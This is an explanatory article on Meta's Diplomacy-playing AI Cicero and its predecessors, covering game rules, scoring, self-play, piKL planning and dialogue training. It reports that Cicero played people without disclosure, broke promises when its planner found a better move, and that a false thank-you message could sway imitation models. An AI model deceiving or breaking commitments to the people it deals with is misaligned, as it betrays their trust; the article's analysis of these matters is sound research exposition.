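# Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing AI: strategy, broken promises and small scale

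## The game of Diplomacy and how programs learn to play it

Cicero is a program that plays the board game Diplomacy and negotiates with the other players in written English. Meta presented it in November 2022, after entering it in forty online games without telling the other players that one of their opponents was a machine. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, called it the first AI agent to reach human-level performance in the game. Earlier programs had beaten people at chess, Go and poker, where talking to an opponent has no value. Diplomacy players spend much of their time talking, and their promises aren't binding, so people still argue about how Cicero won with a fairly small language model and whether it was honest with the people it played.

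### The board and the turn

Allan Calhamer devised Diplomacy in 1954 and published it in 1959. Seven players each take one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The map has 75 provinces on land and sea, and 34 of them contain a supply centre, which counts towards victory and maintains one army or fleet. Russia starts with four centres and four units, and every other power starts with three of each. The remaining twelve centres have no owner at first, but players usually take them within a few moves, and after that they can gain centres only by taking them from each other. A player who holds 18 centres, a majority, wins outright. The only element of chance is the draw for countries at the start.

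A game year has a spring turn and an autumn turn. Each begins with players going off in twos and threes to talk, for half an hour in the first turn and a quarter of an hour in later ones. They may bargain, threaten, spread rumours or lie, and under Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) no agreement is binding, even a written one. Each player then secretly writes one order for every unit, and they all reveal their orders together. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, support another unit or, if it is a fleet at sea, convoy an army. After the autumn turn, players take over the centres their units occupy, then build or remove units until they have as many units as centres.

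In full-press Diplomacy, players may talk to each other. In the no-press variant they only submit orders, which made it easier for programs to attempt.

### Why a player needs help

All units have the same strength, and only one can stand in a province. Suppose France has an army in Marseilles and wants Burgundy, where a German army is holding. If the French army attacks alone, the result is a standoff and neither army moves. France can order a second army, in Gascony, to add its strength to the attack instead of moving. The first two rows below follow an example in the rulebook, and the other two add neighbours under the same rules.

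| Orders around Burgundy | Attack | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| France moves from Marseilles | 1 | 1 | Standoff |
| French army in Gascony supports the move | 2 | 1 | France takes Burgundy; the German army must retreat or disband |
| German army in Munich also supports the defender | 2 | 2 | Standoff |
| English army in Belgium also supports France | 3 | 2 | France takes Burgundy |

With three units and several neighbours, France will seldom have enough armies in one place to get past the third row alone. It can ask England for support, because a player's units may support another player's units as well as each other. The request has to be precise, since a support order works only if it names the exact move that the other unit makes. If the French army goes somewhere else, England's support does nothing.

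France also needs some players to stay out of the way. Any attack on a supporting unit cancels its support, unless the attack comes from the province being attacked. An Italian army in Spain that tried to enter Gascony would reduce the French attack from three to two, even if it failed to get in. So France has a reason to talk to Italy, although Italy has no part in the fight over Burgundy.

England may agree to all this and then order its army to hold. The French player finds out only when everyone's orders are revealed, too late to avoid wasting the turn on a standoff. The rulebook gives a similar example, in which a Russian player promises to leave Prussia but stays, so the German army and fleet that were counting on the province being empty both fail to move.

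### Stabs and demilitarised zones

A stab is an attack on a player who had reason to expect cooperation, but players disagree about how serious the attack has to be. *Stabbing Made Easy*, an article written for players, limits the word to an attack on an ally that wins the game or finishes the ally as a serious opponent. *To Stab or Not To Stab?*, another such article, uses the word more broadly and includes a "little" stab, in which France and Italy agree to keep Piedmont empty, France turns its attention elsewhere, and Italy marches in. A province that two neighbours agree to leave empty is called a demilitarised zone, or DMZ. DMZs matter because an army on the border can threaten several centres at once, and because the agreement frees units for use on another front. Diplomacy experts wrote opening messages as models for Cicero's style, and in one of them Austria offers Germany Tyrolia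 and Bohemia as DMZs.

A broken promise is not always a stab. A player may promise an order in good faith, then change it after hearing something new from a third player, without attacking anybody. Researchers who later counted Cicero's broken commitments therefore checked whether a player gave the order it had promised, whatever the reason.

### Scoring

Many games never produce an outright winner. The remaining players agree to a draw, or the game reaches a time limit, and some rule must then divide the points. The simplest rule gives every survivor an equal share. Cicero's games used another, called sum-of-squares scoring. Under the rules in the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*, a player who reached 18 centres scored 100% and everyone else nothing. If nobody had done so by the end of 1908, each player's share was

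C² ÷ (the sum of C² over all seven players),

where C is the player's number of supply centres. Take a final position in which France holds 12 centres, Russia 9, Turkey 7, England 4 and Italy 2, with Austria and Germany eliminated.

| Power | Centres | Square | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 12 | 144 | 49.0% |
| Russia | 9 | 81 | 27.6% |
| Turkey | 7 | 49 | 16.7% |
| England | 4 | 16 | 5.4% |
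| Italy | 2 | 4 | 1.4% |
| Austria, Germany | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 34 | 294 | 100% |

France has about a third of the centres and nearly half of the points. Equal shares would have given each of the five survivors, including Italy, 20%. Squaring also means that a leader gains most by taking centres from its nearest rival. One more centre taken from Russia would lift France to 56.0%, while one taken from Italy would lift it only to 53.5%. The jump is even larger when two players have 17 centres each, because each scores 50% and one more centre would give either of them 100%.

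The seven players' shares always add up to 100%, so the average share is one seventh, or 14.3%. A program that averages 14.3% is doing as well as its six opponents.

### The terms of machine learning

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and writes by making such predictions one after another. It is a neural network, a large formula whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it.

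A policy gives the probability of each action a player might take in a given position. In Diplomacy, an action is a full set of orders, one for each of the player's units. A policy for France in the Burgundy example might assign 60% to the supported attack and divide the rest among less aggressive plans. A value function estimates each player's expected final score from a given position. A program with both can consider likely actions for every player, work out the resulting positions and compare the estimated scores.

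The policy also narrows a player's possible actions to a short list worth examining, because a program cannot look at every one. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, and the combinations across a player's units exceed 10²⁰ on many turns, compared with at most thousands of options in chess, Go or poker.

Programs can learn a policy in two main ways. In imitation learning, training adjusts a network to give high probability to the moves people made in recorded games. The program learns human habits, along with human mistakes. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, note that pure imitators tend to play worse than the people they copy in chess, Go and Diplomacy. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward), a program plays many games against copies of itself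 and makes the actions that scored well more likely. It can start from random play and needs no human games.

### Why self-play works for two players

Self-play has a mathematical guarantee in two-player games where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The result goes back to John von Neumann's work of 1928.

Call the players A and B. Let u(x, y) be A's expected score when A follows policy x and B follows policy y, so that B's score is −u(x, y). A pair of policies (x\*, y\*) is a Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing policy alone. For B, doing better means making u smaller. So the statement that B cannot improve on y\* is the same as the statement that

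u(x\*, y) ≥ u(x\*, y\*) for every policy y.

Whatever B does, A gets at least the equilibrium score. If the game favours neither side, that score is zero, so A does not lose on average to any opponent, including those unlike any it met in training.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how self-play can reach an equilibrium. A copy that favours rock teaches the other copy to play paper, which teaches the first to play scissors, and the cycle repeats. Some algorithms get round this by tracking how much better each alternative would have done so far and shifting probability towards those with the largest totals. The current policy may keep changing, but its average over all rounds settles at a third for each choice, which no opponent can beat on average. In principle, the same procedure works for any finite two-player zero-sum game, given enough computing power and a large enough network.

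### Why the guarantee fails among allies

The proof relied on B's score being the negative of A's, but with seven players no score is simply the negative of another. The seven shares still add up to a constant, but France and England can both gain at Germany's expense. England cannot gain by leaving its equilibrium policy, but doing so could now hurt France. An equilibrium policy protects France only while the other six players follow the same equilibrium, and there may be a great many equilibria.

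In the Burgundy example, a lone German army defends the province, with a French army in Marseilles and an English army in Belgium. Suppose France and England have a deal elsewhere that makes them indifferent to which of them takes Burgundy. France can attack with English support, or England can attack with French support. Both plans succeed, and neither player would want to switch alone. If the two follow different plans, they fail, because either both attack without support and produce a standoff, or both order support and neither attacks. A program that only played with copies of itself could settle on one plan and always succeed with them. It would fail every time with people who use the other plan, and more self-play would only reinforce its choice.

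In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA by self-play alone, with no human games. On the ordinary map but with only two powers, France and Austria, it beat top human players, averaging 87% over 26 games, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. They then trained it for the seven-player game without talking. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program built on human games, scored 11.0%, below the 14.3% expected if the programs were equally strong. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%.

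The reverse match and a further test both make it hard to believe that DORA scored 11.0% simply because it was a slightly weaker player. In the further test, the researchers trained DORA a second time, changing only the random starting point. A single copy from one run scored 7.5% against six copies from the other, and 3.2% when the runs were swapped. The two programs could not work together even though they were trained by the same method, as one would expect if each had developed its own conventions. *No Press Diplomacy* (2019) reports a related result, in which a program that had learned from human games how to coordinate support orders appeared to lose some of that skill after further training by self-play.

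Self-play can still work without the guarantee in some games with more than two players. It produced very strong programs for six-player poker, where players have little reason to cooperate. It runs into trouble when players need to cooperate, especially through language. Two copies of a program that could send each other any string of symbols might well develop a code that worked perfectly for them, but they would have no reason to arrive at English. In the Cicero paper, Bakhtin and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents trained by self-play succeeded at their task in a language no person could read. In their view, even unlimited computing power would not restore the guarantee, because the program lacks information about how people behave and cannot get it from its own games.

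## 2019 to 2022: programs that played without talking

Records of human games can supply the information about people that self-play lacks. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers tried several ways of using these records in no-press Diplomacy and arrived at piKL, a planning method that Meta later extended for Cicero to take account of conversation.

### Imitating people

Before 2019, Diplomacy programs followed rules that their programmers wrote by hand. The strongest was Albert, which estimated how likely its orders were to succeed and could form alliances without exchanging messages. *No Press Diplomacy* introduced DipNet, a neural network that researchers at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and at the University of Michigan trained on a collection of 156,468 human games. Players could talk in about two thirds of those games, but the collection left out their messages.

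DipNet takes as input the current position and the orders from the last movement turn. It treats the map as 81 connected locations (the 75 provinces and six separate coasts), and each of its 16 layers combines every location's information with that of its neighbours. A second part of the network then produces the player's orders one unit at a time. Each order depends on the ones before it, which helps a support order match the move it supports.

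Given the orders a person had already written for other units, DipNet predicted the next unit's order correctly 61.3% of the time. It predicted a player's whole set of orders correctly 23.5% of the time. This accuracy was enough to beat Albert, a program that used hand-written rules. One DipNet playing six copies of Albert won 28.9% of its games outright, while one Albert playing six DipNets won 5.8%.

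The researchers then gave DipNet about a million steps of self-play, and its rating did not improve. They measured the loss of coordination by counting how often a unit's support for another power's unit made the difference between success and failure. This happened 10.2% of the time for the imitation version and 5.3% after self-play.

### Improving on the imitation

A team at DeepMind found a way to improve play through further training. Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, started with an improved version of DipNet and had it play practice games. At each turn, their program drew possible actions for one player and guesses about what the other six would do. It tried every action against the same guesses, estimated the resulting positions with a value function and played the action with the highest average estimate.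 The team trained the network to predict these choices, then repeated the cycle with the new network.

A program that learns to beat only the latest version of itself can go round in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. The variant that did best overall therefore learned to beat a mixture of all its earlier versions. Half of the actions it considered still came from the original model, which imitated human play.

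One of these agents scored 19.4% against six DipNets, and one DipNet scored 0.8% against six copies of that agent. A win counted as 100%, and survivors of an unfinished game shared the points equally. The agents' gains against DipNet soon levelled off, but they kept improving against a mixture of other trained agents. Opponents designed to exploit them scored as much as 48%. All these games were between programs, and Anthony and colleagues listed human-level play among the open questions.

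### Searching at every turn

A program can also leave its network alone and plan during the game. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, did this at Facebook AI Research with a program called SearchBot. They first trained an imitation network on 46,148 games from the website webDiplomacy, using only the actions of players with above-average ratings. The network supplied both a policy and a value function. At each turn SearchBot went through these steps:

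1. For each of the seven players, it listed the actions that the imitation policy made most likely, usually five for every unit the player had.
2. To judge a combination of actions, it played the game forward for two or three movement turns, with everyone following the imitation policy, and then used the value function to estimate each player's final score.
3. It ran between 256 and 4,096 rounds of the kind of procedure that settles rock-paper-scissors, adjusting every player's probabilities after each round.
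4. It drew its own action from the policy it had reached in the last round.

A turn took between two and twenty minutes on one graphics processor. Against six copies of DipNet, the imitation network scored 20.2% alone and 51.1% with search.

SearchBot also played 116 anonymous games against people on webDiplomacy. Its average score was 26.6%, nearly twice the 14.3% of an average player, and it ranked 17th among 901 no-press players. The researchers kept fixing and updating the program over the three months of play, and most of the games divided draws equally instead of by sum-of-squares, so the conditions were not perfectly controlled.

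A second test checked whether people could learn to beat SearchBot with practice. Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, played 35 games against six copies of each program. They averaged 39.1% against DipNet, 22.5% against the imitation network and 5.7% against SearchBot, which they played last, after gaining experience against the other two. All of their points against SearchBot came from games as France. A trained opponent did find weaknesses in a faster but weaker copy of SearchBot, scoring at least 42% against it.

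Late in the game, when one power was about to win, SearchBot sometimes kept attacking players whose help it needed to stop the leader. Gray and colleagues found that in some of these positions, none of the actions on its short list could prevent the loss.

A different problem shows up in a calculation they published for Turkey's first turn. The imitation network gave a 62% probability to an opening that moves the army in Smyrna to Constantinople, and 25% to a version that moves it to Armenia, next to Russia. The search estimated Turkey's final score at 12.8% with the first opening and 13.8% with the second. Because of that one-point difference, it cut the probability of the usual opening to 3% and raised the other to 83%.

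SearchBot used the same calculation to predict its opponents. Playing as Russia, it would have expected the Armenian opening most of the time, although the people in its training games preferred the other opening. Human play determined which actions went on the list, but the search then ignored how often people chose each one.

### Training without human games

SearchBot could choose only from actions that its imitation network suggested. DORA, which Bakhtin and colleagues trained by self-play alone, needed another way to find good actions. In their example from the two-player game, France has a strong position unless Austria finds one of two actions. The chance of drawing either at random is about one in a million.

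DORA looked for new actions by altering ones it already rated highly. It picked a place on the map and randomly changed the orders of the units next to it. If an altered action did better against the other players' current policies, DORA added it to the list and recalculated the equilibrium. Over time its network learned to suggest such actions directly.

The networks were small. One with SearchBot's design had 46.8 million parameters, and a newer design with 24.8 million was clearly stronger in the two-player game. For seven players the researchers used a still smaller design, with 9.3 million parameters when one network did both jobs. Cicero's language model had nearly 300 times as many parameters as that seven-player network.

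DORA had weaknesses even in the two-player game, where it had beaten top players. A program trained only to beat DORA won 90.5% of their games.

Bakhtin and colleagues also started with networks trained to imitate human games and improved them through self-play. They got the best results when they kept using the imitation network to propose actions throughout training. One copy of this program scored 36.3% against six SearchBots, and one SearchBot scored 0.5% against six copies of it. Against six DORAs, however, one copy scored only 3.2%.

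Starting from human play therefore produced a program that was much stronger among human-like players, but it did not keep playing like a person. In later tests on human games, its most likely order for a unit matched the person's in only 37.8% of cases, compared with 29.1% for DORA. Self-play had changed how the program chose among actions, though the list of actions still came from human play.

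### How piKL keeps a planner close to human play

The tests come from *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021), which also proposed a remedy. Its method, piKL, penalizes a player more the further it departs from what people usually do. A player will then do something unusual only if the extra score outweighs the penalty.

For one player, let τ(a) be the probability that the anchor policy gives to action a. The anchor policy is the imitation of human play, and it stays fixed. Let π(a) be the probability that the player actually gives the action, and Q(a) the final score the player can expect after taking it, given what the others do. The method measures the distance between the two policies with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

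D(π, τ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / τ(a)),

where the sum runs over all the actions and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero if the policies are identical and positive otherwise. It becomes large when π often chooses something that τ makes very unlikely. The player's utility is its expected score minus λ times this distance:

U(π) = Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ D(π, τ).

The number λ sets the price of departing from human habits. The policy with the highest utility is

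π\*(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ).

Z only makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, take the logarithm of the formula for π\* and rearrange it:

Q(a) = λ log π\*(a) − λ log τ(a) + λ log Z.

Now put this expression in place of Q(a) in the utility. The terms with log τ(a) cancel, which leaves

U(π) = λ log Z − λ Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π\*(a)) = λ log Z − λ D(π, π\*).

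The term λ log Z does not depend on the player's policy π. The divergence D(π, π\*) is never negative and is zero only if π equals π\*, so the utility is highest when the player chooses π\*.

Suppose France is deciding whether to hold its position or attack Burgundy. In similar positions, people hold 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time. The planner estimates that France will end with 10% of the points if it holds and 14% if it attacks. The formula multiplies the odds of attacking, initially 1 to 4, by exp(0.04/λ).

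| λ | Hold | Attack | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor policy alone | 80% | 20% | 10.8% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 22% | 10.9% |
| 0.03 | 51% | 49% | 11.9% |
| 0.001 | almost 0% | almost 100% | 14.0% |

With λ = 0.3, France hardly departs from habit, because the penalty is large relative to the four extra points. At 0.03 it mixes the two actions almost evenly, for a utility of 0.113. Copying the anchor policy would give 0.108, and always attacking would give 0.092 after a penalty of 0.048. At 0.001 the penalty has little effect, and France attacks nearly every time. Whatever the value of λ, an action with zero probability under the anchor policy is never played.

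### From one player to seven

The example treats France's expected scores as known, but they depend on what the other six players do, and each of them faces the same kind of choice. The planner therefore works in rounds. In each round every player gets a policy, and the planner draws an action from it. It then works out how well each of a player's possible actions would have done against the actions drawn for the others. Averaging these results over the rounds so far gives Q, and the policy for round t is proportional to

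exp((Q(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ + λ)).

The number κ keeps the policies from changing too sharply in the early rounds, when the averages rest on few samples. It shrinks towards zero over the rounds, and once it is negligible the expression becomes τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ), as in the French example. Setting λ to zero removes the anchor and gives an ordinary equilibrium search, much like SearchBot's.

Jacob and colleagues proved that, in the long run, the resulting policy's divergence from the anchor is at most the largest possible reward divided by λ. They also proved that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the method comes close to a Nash equilibrium, and closer as λ gets smaller.

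They then tested how well the method predicted people's orders in 226 no-press games and how well it scored against six copies of the imitation policy. With λ = 0.1, it predicted the orders about as accurately as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without an anchor, and its predictions were about 6% more accurate. The small penalty probably made the program stronger because the planner predicts its opponents better when it assumes that they also keep to human habits.

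Jacob and colleagues also ran games with players drawn at random from a pool of eight programs. The version with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9%, and an otherwise similar program without an anchor averaged 31.3%. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so some of the difference could be luck, and the gain in predicting people's moves is the more solid result.

Chess gives a reason to expect that gain. Strong players plan ahead, so a model that also plans predicts their moves better than one that only imitates them. When the same researchers added a similar search to Maia, a set of networks that imitate chess players at different ratings, the share of moves predicted correctly rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated around 1900 and hardly rose for players rated around 1100.

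### Not knowing who the opponent is

Using a single λ means modeling every opponent as equally attached to habit. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues changed this with Diplodocus, a program that draws each player's λ from a range of values in each round of planning. The range represents uncertainty about what type of player is at the board. A player with a high λ mostly follows the anchor policy, and one with a low λ mostly goes after points.

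The difference is clearest for blunders. Suppose that in some position people make a sound move 90% of the time and a blunder 10% of the time. The sound move has an expected score of 35%, and the blunder 5%. If everyone has λ = 0.03, the formula gives the blunder a probability of about one in 200,000, and a planner relying on the formula would have no reason to prepare for it. If half the players have λ = 0.3 instead, the probability is about one in fifty. The planner can then prepare for the blunder, for example by keeping a unit where it could take advantage.

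Diplodocus uses the range of λ values to predict the other players but plays with a low λ itself. The others don't know its type, so they can be expected to treat it as an ordinary member of the group. The original piKL tied these two choices together. If both the group and the program had a very high λ, the program would imitate people. If both were close to zero, it would return to an ordinary equilibrium search. With a high λ for the group and a low one for itself, it plays the best reply to people who follow their habits.

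*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) describes a similar approach for Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The approach also uses a range of λ values to represent players of different skill, and it keeps the anchor fixed throughout training so that the program does not drift away from human conventions.

Diplodocus also brought back self-play. Like DORA, it updated its networks after calculating a policy for each turn, but the calculation now included the penalty for departing from the human anchor. Self-play could improve the program's estimates of who was winning, and the penalty limited the private conventions that had made DORA a poor partner.

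The researchers tested Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, and the players did not know one another's identities. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and they came first and third on a rating that allowed for the strength of opponents.

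The 200 games also included other programs, so each version of Diplodocus played in only some of them, and a few different results could have changed the exact ranking. Luck is a less likely explanation for both versions finishing near the top against such a varied group. SearchBot had already shown that planning on top of imitation could match good players. Diplodocus showed that self-play could improve on this as long as the program stayed close to human play. Its researchers later used it as a comparison in tests of Cicero.

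### Agreements and the players who break them

None of these programs could make a deal. In the human games that the DipNet researchers collected, players supported other powers' units about as often with conversation (full-press) as without it (no-press), but the support was decisive 23.6% of the time in full-press games and 7.7% in no-press games. Talking is the easiest way to match a support order to another player's move, though it may not explain the whole difference, because the two kinds of game may attract different players.

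*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) appeared in *Nature Communications* two weeks after Meta presented Cicero. It describes DeepMind agents that could agree on contracts about their joint plans without using natural language. Such contracts leave less room than English sentences for argument about what a player promised. Agents that could negotiate outperformed agents that could not.

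However, the contracts were not binding, and groups of negotiating agents were vulnerable to a member that made agreements and then broke them. The breaker has an advantage because it knows from the agreement what its partner is about to do. In the Piedmont stab described earlier, Italy could count on France's attention being elsewhere.

How much a player gains by breaking an agreement depends on how the other player responds. Suppose moving into Piedmont is worth four points of final score to Italy, and continued cooperation with France is worth six. Italy gets both if France keeps making agreements as though nothing had happened, but if France stops cooperating, Italy gains four points and loses six. Breaking the agreement would still benefit Italy near the end of a game, when there is little cooperation left to lose.

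Kramár and colleagues made their agents inclined to punish players who broke contracts, which greatly reduced the advantage of breaking them. Communication in the resulting groups was mostly truthful. The game's rules did not forbid agents from breaking their word, so the expected reaction of the others made keeping it worthwhile.

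## 2022: how Cicero worked

DeepMind's negotiating agents exchanged contracts in a fixed form, so the terms were unambiguous. Cicero had to infer agreements from messages that people typed, and its own messages had to fit its planned moves. Meta's researchers split the work between a dialogue model, which wrote the messages, and a planner, which predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's orders. The planner steered the conversation by giving the dialogue model an intent, which listed the orders planned for the sender and recipient of the next message.

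### One turn, step by step

An example in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* has Cicero playing Austria. It has asked Italy to support its move from Vienna to Bohemia, and Italy asks for support into Bulgaria in return. Cicero then goes through these steps:

1. A model that imitates people predicts orders for all seven players from the board, the recent orders and Austria's conversations. These predictions are the anchor policies.
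2. The planner adjusts the predictions by estimating what each player stands to gain, and chooses a full set of orders for Austria.
3. The program picks orders that Italy might plausibly give and that would help Austria, such as support from Tyrolia for the move to Bohemia. Austria's planned orders and these Italian orders form the intent.
4. The dialogue model writes several possible replies that fit the intent.
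5. Filters reject replies that make no sense, contradict the plan or reveal too much. Cicero sends one that passes, which in the example tells Italy that Serbia will support its move to Bulgaria.

Each new message, sent or received, restarts the process. When time runs out, Cicero submits the orders it calculated most recently. Its games against people allowed five minutes for negotiation, and Cicero took 10 to 30 seconds to produce a message.

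### Why imitation alone is too trusting

For the predictions in the first step, the researchers took a language model called BART and trained it on Diplomacy conversations, then trained it further to predict the orders that people gave at the end of a turn. According to Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), programs that simply play the orders such a model predicts as most likely are fairly weak and very easy to exploit.

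The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models* illustrates the problem with a position in which the model predicts England's orders. It first gives a probability of about 94% to England convoying an army to Norway, a natural move after the English opening. Russia, which would much prefer the army to go elsewhere, then writes, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England has not agreed to this, but the same model now gives 85% to a convoy to Belgium.

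The model had learned a real pattern. People seldom thank someone for an agreement that doesn't exist, so in the training games a thank-you message nearly always followed an agreement. But the model had no way to learn that the agreement caused the thanks and not the reverse. More human games would probably not have helped, because they would contain the same pattern.

Researchers had seen this weakness in earlier negotiation programs. In SuperDataScience's *Astonishing CICERO negotiates and builds trust with humans using natural language* (2023), Alexander Miller, a research manager on Cicero, recalled that those programs would hand over whatever a person thanked them for.

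Cicero's planner adjusted the imitation model's forecast to account for what each player stood to gain. Russia's message changed the forecast, but not the number of points England could expect from a convoy to Norway. The planner handled lies the same way, and Cicero had no separate lie detector during play. If Italy promised to stay out of Trieste but had a lot to gain by attacking it, the planner raised the probability of an attack.

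### Predicting players who talk in private

The planner starts with a short list of 35 sets of orders for each player. The imitation model supplies 30 candidates, but it is slow and can miss good moves that people seldom think of. The program therefore also draws up to 1,024 sets of orders from a faster network, which was trained through self-play and receives no messages, and keeps the 30 that this network rates most likely. The imitation model scores these as well, and the 35 it rates most likely among all 60 make the list. An excellent move can still drop out if people would almost never make it in that situation.

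Diplodocus ran the piKL calculation for all seven players at once. In a game with private conversations, this would let players react to things they could not know. If Cicero, playing Italy, discusses a move to Venice with Austria, France does not know about it and should not adjust its orders. Cicero also does not know what other players have agreed with each other, such as whether Germany has promised France support into the Ruhr or into Munich.

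The researchers therefore had the planner run a separate 256-round calculation for each pairing of Cicero with one of its six opponents. In the calculation for Italy and Austria, for example, the rounds work as in ordinary piKL, except that only these two players' policies change. The planner takes the other five players' orders from the self-play network.

The size of the penalty, λ, varied from round to round, as in Diplodocus. Cicero drew it from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, to cover both players who mostly chase points and players who mostly do what the conversation suggests. It raised all six values in positions where the result was very uncertain, because the researchers had the impression that people pay less attention to small differences in value in such positions. On the first turn it multiplied them by ten, so it predicted the variety of openings that people play and played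 a similar variety itself.

The six calculations produce separate predictions, and treating these as independent would miss any agreements among the other players. Suppose Germany is equally likely to support a French move into the Ruhr or into Munich, and France is equally likely to move to either. If the planner draws their orders independently, the support matches the move only half the time, but the orders of two players who have talked will match more often.

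The self-play network can supply the missing connection, because it predicts all the players' orders jointly. The planner draws 1,000 combinations of orders from its six predictions and gives each combination the weight

w(a) = P(a) / (P₁(a₁) × P₂(a₂) × … × P₆(a₆)).

Here P(a) is the probability that the self-play network gives to the whole combination, and P₁(a₁) to P₆(a₆) are the probabilities it gives to each player's orders separately. In the example, suppose the network gives 40% to each of the two matching pairs and 10% to each mismatch. Each pair would have a probability of 25% if the players acted independently, so matching pairs get a weight of 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 and mismatches get 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. After weighting, the support matches the move 80% of the time. This lets Cicero prepare for a joint attack without seeing any of the messages that arranged it.

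### Choosing Cicero's own orders

The planner now has a prediction for the other six players taken together. For each set of orders a on Cicero's own list, it calculates

u(a) + 0.003 × log τ(a)

and chooses the orders with the highest total. The term u(a) is the final score Cicero can expect if it gives those orders and the others play as predicted. The term τ(a) is the probability of the orders under Cicero's own anchor policy, which depends on its conversations.

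Under the piKL formula with λ = 0.003, the orders with the highest total are the most probable. Ordinary piKL draws an action at random from the policy, but Cicero always takes the most probable one because it needs a single plan to talk about.

The second term acts as a small charge on orders that people would be unlikely to give after the same conversation. In percentage points of final score, it comes to this:

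| Probability under the anchor policy | Charge |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 0.7 points |
| 1% | 1.4 points |
| 0.1% | 2.1 points |

These charges explain why Russia's trick has little effect on Cicero. Suppose the false message leaves the anchor policy with 85% on Belgium and 15% on Norway. The charge is then 0.05 points for Belgium and 0.57 for Norway, so Cicero, playing England, would still go to Norway if the planner rated it more than about half a point better than Belgium.

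Cicero's own assurances have the same limited force. They affect its final choice only by making some orders more likely under the anchor policy, so Cicero can still choose a sufficiently better alternative, which is one way it came to break promises. The value 0.003 is near the bottom of the range the planner uses for other players, so the conversation influenced what Cicero expected from others more than what it did itself.

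In another example, Cicero plays France and is stuck in a fight with England that both would do better to end, so it has proposed that they disengage. The researchers gave it three different replies and looked at how its plan changed.

If England agrees, the planner estimates an 85% chance that England will withdraw its fleet from the English Channel to the North Sea. Cicero then backs off its own fleet, as it had offered, and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England replies that it can't trust Cicero after being attacked all game, the planner estimates about a 90% chance that England will attack. Cicero then attacks Edinburgh and keeps its armies where they can defend.

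In the remaining case, England agrees on condition that Cicero's armies leave Kiel and Holland. An imitation model might well accept this. Cicero's planner rejects it because leaving both places would make France too vulnerable, but Cicero still withdraws its fleet.

### Learning what a position is worth

The planner's choices depend on its value function, and human games could not train a very good one. Meta had only about 100,000 final results from these games, and a game's final result is an unreliable guide to the value of one position in the middle of it.

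Self-play can generate far more games, but simulating every player's conversations in each one would have taken a huge amount of computation, so Cicero's self-play contained no messages. The researchers reasoned that the effects of conversation already show up in the orders. When two players arrange a supported attack, the support and the move appear together in the record, and a network that learns to predict all seven players' orders jointly picks up that pattern without seeing the messages.

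They trained such a network on human games, with and without conversation, and used it as the anchor. Let a be a combination of orders for all seven players, with aᵢ as player i's part. The probability of the combination is proportional to

τ(a) exp(Σ Qᵢ(aᵢ)/λ),

where Qᵢ(aᵢ) is player i's expected score from its own orders and the sum runs over the seven players. Ordinary piKL has a separate anchor for each player. Here τ covers all of them together, so combinations that people often coordinate keep a higher probability than the players' separate habits would give them.

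With 35 sets of orders for each of the seven players, there are about 64 billion combinations, too many to evaluate on every turn. The program approximated the result with 100 samples, weighted by a method like that of Cicero's planner. It then moved the self-play network a small step towards that result and continued playing. The anchor stayed fixed throughout, and λ was 0.03.

The researchers compared this value function with others by putting one planning agent among six imitation agents that coordinated their orders. The planning agent averaged 55% with Cicero's value function, 47% with one from Diplodocus's method of self-play, and 45% or 46% with those based only on human games. In a pool of planning agents that acted independently, Cicero's value function scored 22% and the one from Diplodocus's method 26%, because expecting cooperation was a disadvantage when nobody cooperated. All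 of these opponents were programs, but people who can talk in private are more like the group that coordinated.

### Training the dialogue model

The planner's decisions reach the other players through the dialogue model. Meta built this model from R2C2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters that had been trained on internet text to repair deliberately damaged passages. The website webDiplomacy supplied anonymized records of 125,261 games, of which 40,408 included conversation, with 12,901,662 messages in all. The researchers set aside 20,563 messages for checking and trained R2C2 on the rest.

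The model's task was to predict a message from one player to another. Its input was text containing:

- the messages that the sender had exchanged with all six other players;
- the position, the recent orders and any votes for a draw;
- the settings of the game, the current turn and the time since the last message;
- the sender's rating, on a scale from 1 to 5;
- the intent.

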